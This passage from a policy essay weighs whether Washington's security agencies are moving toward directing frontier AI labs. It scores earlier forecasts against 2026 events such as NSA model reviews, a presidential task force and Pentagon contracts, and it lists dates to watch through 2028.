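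The Cairo Review's mid-2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a similar escalation, in which the government first gets to see what companies are doing, then sets conditions on access and releases, and finally brings the companies into its own operations through classified work and priority access to chips and power. The essay judged that soft nationalization was "already underway" but formal nationalization was not close.

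The earlier steps don't necessarily lead to security agencies directing AI companies. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption for security reasons, with the NSA closely involved, but the government never ran the software companies. It relaxed most of the rules in 2000.

### The record to December 2026

| Step | What the forecasts predicted | What has happened | Score |
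|---|---|---|---|
| A capability with military value appears | Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* both expected hacking to matter | Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified systems, and the NSA used it | Happened |
| Officials are alarmed | Aschenbrenner: in about 2026 or 2027 | The Treasury Secretary and the Federal Reserve's chair urged banks to look for holes in their defenses | Happened |
| The government restricts access | Cheng and Katzke: limits on customers and deployment | Commerce restricted two Anthropic models, but for only 18 days | Partly happened |
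| Security agencies gain a say | All three, in different forms | The NSA Director decides which models are "covered", and the Director of National Intelligence leads the task force | Happened |
| The government directs releases | Cheng and Katzke: growing control over deployment | OpenAI limited a release on request, and Anthropic made promises about future models | Partly happened |
| Security agencies direct development | *AI 2027*: joint management in October 2027; Aschenbrenner: a government project by 2027 or 2028 | Companies still choose what to build | Not happened, and not yet due |

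The forecasters predicted the early steps fairly well. Alarm arose about when Aschenbrenner expected it, and hacking caused it. Anthropic briefed officials on a model it was withholding from the public, ten months earlier than OpenBrain does in the scenario. The Pentagon's purchases also grew earlier than forecast, though not quietly. Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) reports a public argument in March over whether a contract allowing "all lawful purposes" would permit mass surveillance.

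These successes are weaker evidence for the last step than they seem, because someone who expected only ordinary regulation could also have predicted that a powerful hacking tool would alarm officials and lead to restrictions. Aschenbrenner's prediction of "some form" of government project is also vague enough that a large defense contract might seem to fulfill it. A fairer test is whether officials decide what the leading companies train.

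*Dawn of the “national security” tier of AI*, a 2026 forum post written when the White House was first considering vetting models, predicted that any AI above a certain level of general intelligence would probably go into a national-security tier. Mythos 5 fits this description, but Anthropic already sells the more heavily safeguarded version, Fable 5, to the public, which counts against the forecast.

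### The evidence against a takeover

The trend toward government control has not been steady. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing and leaves participation voluntary, and in one respect the government now has less power to compel disclosure than it had in 2023. According to the Cairo Review essay, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers of powerful models to share their safety-test results. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

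The law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) warns that the voluntary arrangement may become a standard of care, the level of caution that courts expect of a responsible company. A developer that skipped the government's review and then caused an accident might look negligent. But a court would apply that standard after an accident, which is different from the NSA blocking a model's release.

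Civilian officials share the task force's leadership, though reports differ on how equally. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names the Federal Trade Commission's chairman and the intelligence director as its joint heads. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, lists the chairman as one of three vice chairs. It also cites officials who said the task force would leave industry as the main manager of AI risks, which seems inconsistent with a government preparing to run the industry.

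The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also contradicted the forecasts that the state will draw an essential company closer. The Pentagon did threaten to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, but then distanced itself from the company and bought from a competitor.

The best evidence on the other side is the Department of War's request for $58.5 billion for AI and related command systems in fiscal year 2027, reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026). The request includes $46 billion for a "sovereign AI Arsenal" and for deploying frontier models across the department. Dean Ball, the OpenAI hire in the title, fears that moving evaluation into agencies this large and secretive will blur the line between regulator and customer. OpenAI would gain from lighter oversight, but the conflict he describes is real. Congress still has to fund the request, and much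 of the money could go to buying AI from companies that stay independent.

The government may also become a part owner. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) describes a plan backed by Trump and OpenAI under which AI companies would voluntarily donate shares to the federal government. Industry sources guessed that the stakes would be 1% to 5%. Stakes that small wouldn't give the government control, but they would give it a financial interest in the success of the companies it oversees.

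Some experts fear the reverse, that AI companies will gain power over the governments supposed to oversee them. Respondents to a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) survey of 350 experts named this risk, known as regulatory capture, as a top concern. Both fears could come true at once, because an agency that depends on a company's model may be able to demand favors from the company and still be reluctant to restrict it.

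### What could reverse the trend

The NSA's new role comes from presidential documents, which the next president could revoke as easily as Trump revoked Biden's. Congress could act sooner. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will investigate what AI companies have been doing for the past two years. Several bills would put oversight in the Commerce Department, while the Gottheimer–Lawler bill would make the NSA's reviews mandatory. Trump could veto any of them. The new Congress makes a change more likely, but that change could either strengthen or weaken the NSA's role.

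Courts could weaken the last step of the mechanism. If the full appeals court in Washington overturns the Pentagon's remaining designation of Anthropic, companies will have less to fear from refusing a military customer. A ruling for the Pentagon would have the opposite effect. Neither ruling would have much effect on informal requests, which companies usually grant without going to court.

A major accident could shift oversight toward either civilian or security agencies, depending on who is harmed. If a chatbot injured many children, the public would probably look to consumer and health regulators, and the NSA's benchmark would be irrelevant. If an AI-assisted attack shut down hospitals, more people would want security agencies to lead. The task force seems better prepared for the second case. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the studies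 it commissioned cover cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control and accountability of models. None of the three is specifically about consumers or workers.

Open-weight models are the hardest development to reconcile with the forecasts. Aschenbrenner expected them to lag a couple of years behind closed models, but UK AISI put the gap on cyber tasks at months. A gap that short limits what the government can achieve by controlling a closed model. The Cairo Review adds that discretionary American controls make open models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive to customers. Officials might stop trying to restrict models and concentrate on repairing networks. They might instead try to control chips or the publication of weights, which would extend the security agencies' reach.

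### Dates to watch

The task force's report is due around 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from the announcement, or in the second week of February if they run from its first meeting. The charter allows an extension, so a delay would mean little. According to the Hindustan Times, the charter also allows the task force's functions to pass to a government agency. The choice of agency would be one of the clearest signs available of whether security agencies will lead oversight of frontier AI.

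| Date | Event | Evidence for a takeover | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | The new Congress meets | It advances mandatory NSA reviews | It advances a civilian tester with money and legal powers |
| February 2027 | The task force's report | It gives lasting functions to an intelligence agency | It gives them to CAISI or another civilian body |
| May 2027 | *AI 2027*'s date for the clearance requirement | Contracts require clearances for everyone who works on frontier models | Only staff on classified projects need them |
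| October 2027 | *AI 2027*'s date for joint management | Officials take part in running a leading company | They only test its models |
| End of 2027 | Metaculus' veto question closes | A security agency can block a release | Nobody can, or only a civilian agency or a judge |
| End of 2028 | Aschenbrenner's window for a government project closes | Officials decide what the leading companies train | The companies still decide |

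Outsiders might notice some of these changes late because contract terms are often confidential and the Pentagon has become less open about who runs its own AI work. In November it renamed its main AI office the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's website now lists only two of its leaders and that spokespeople wouldn't confirm who was in charge of Maven, the military's main AI system for command and intelligence.
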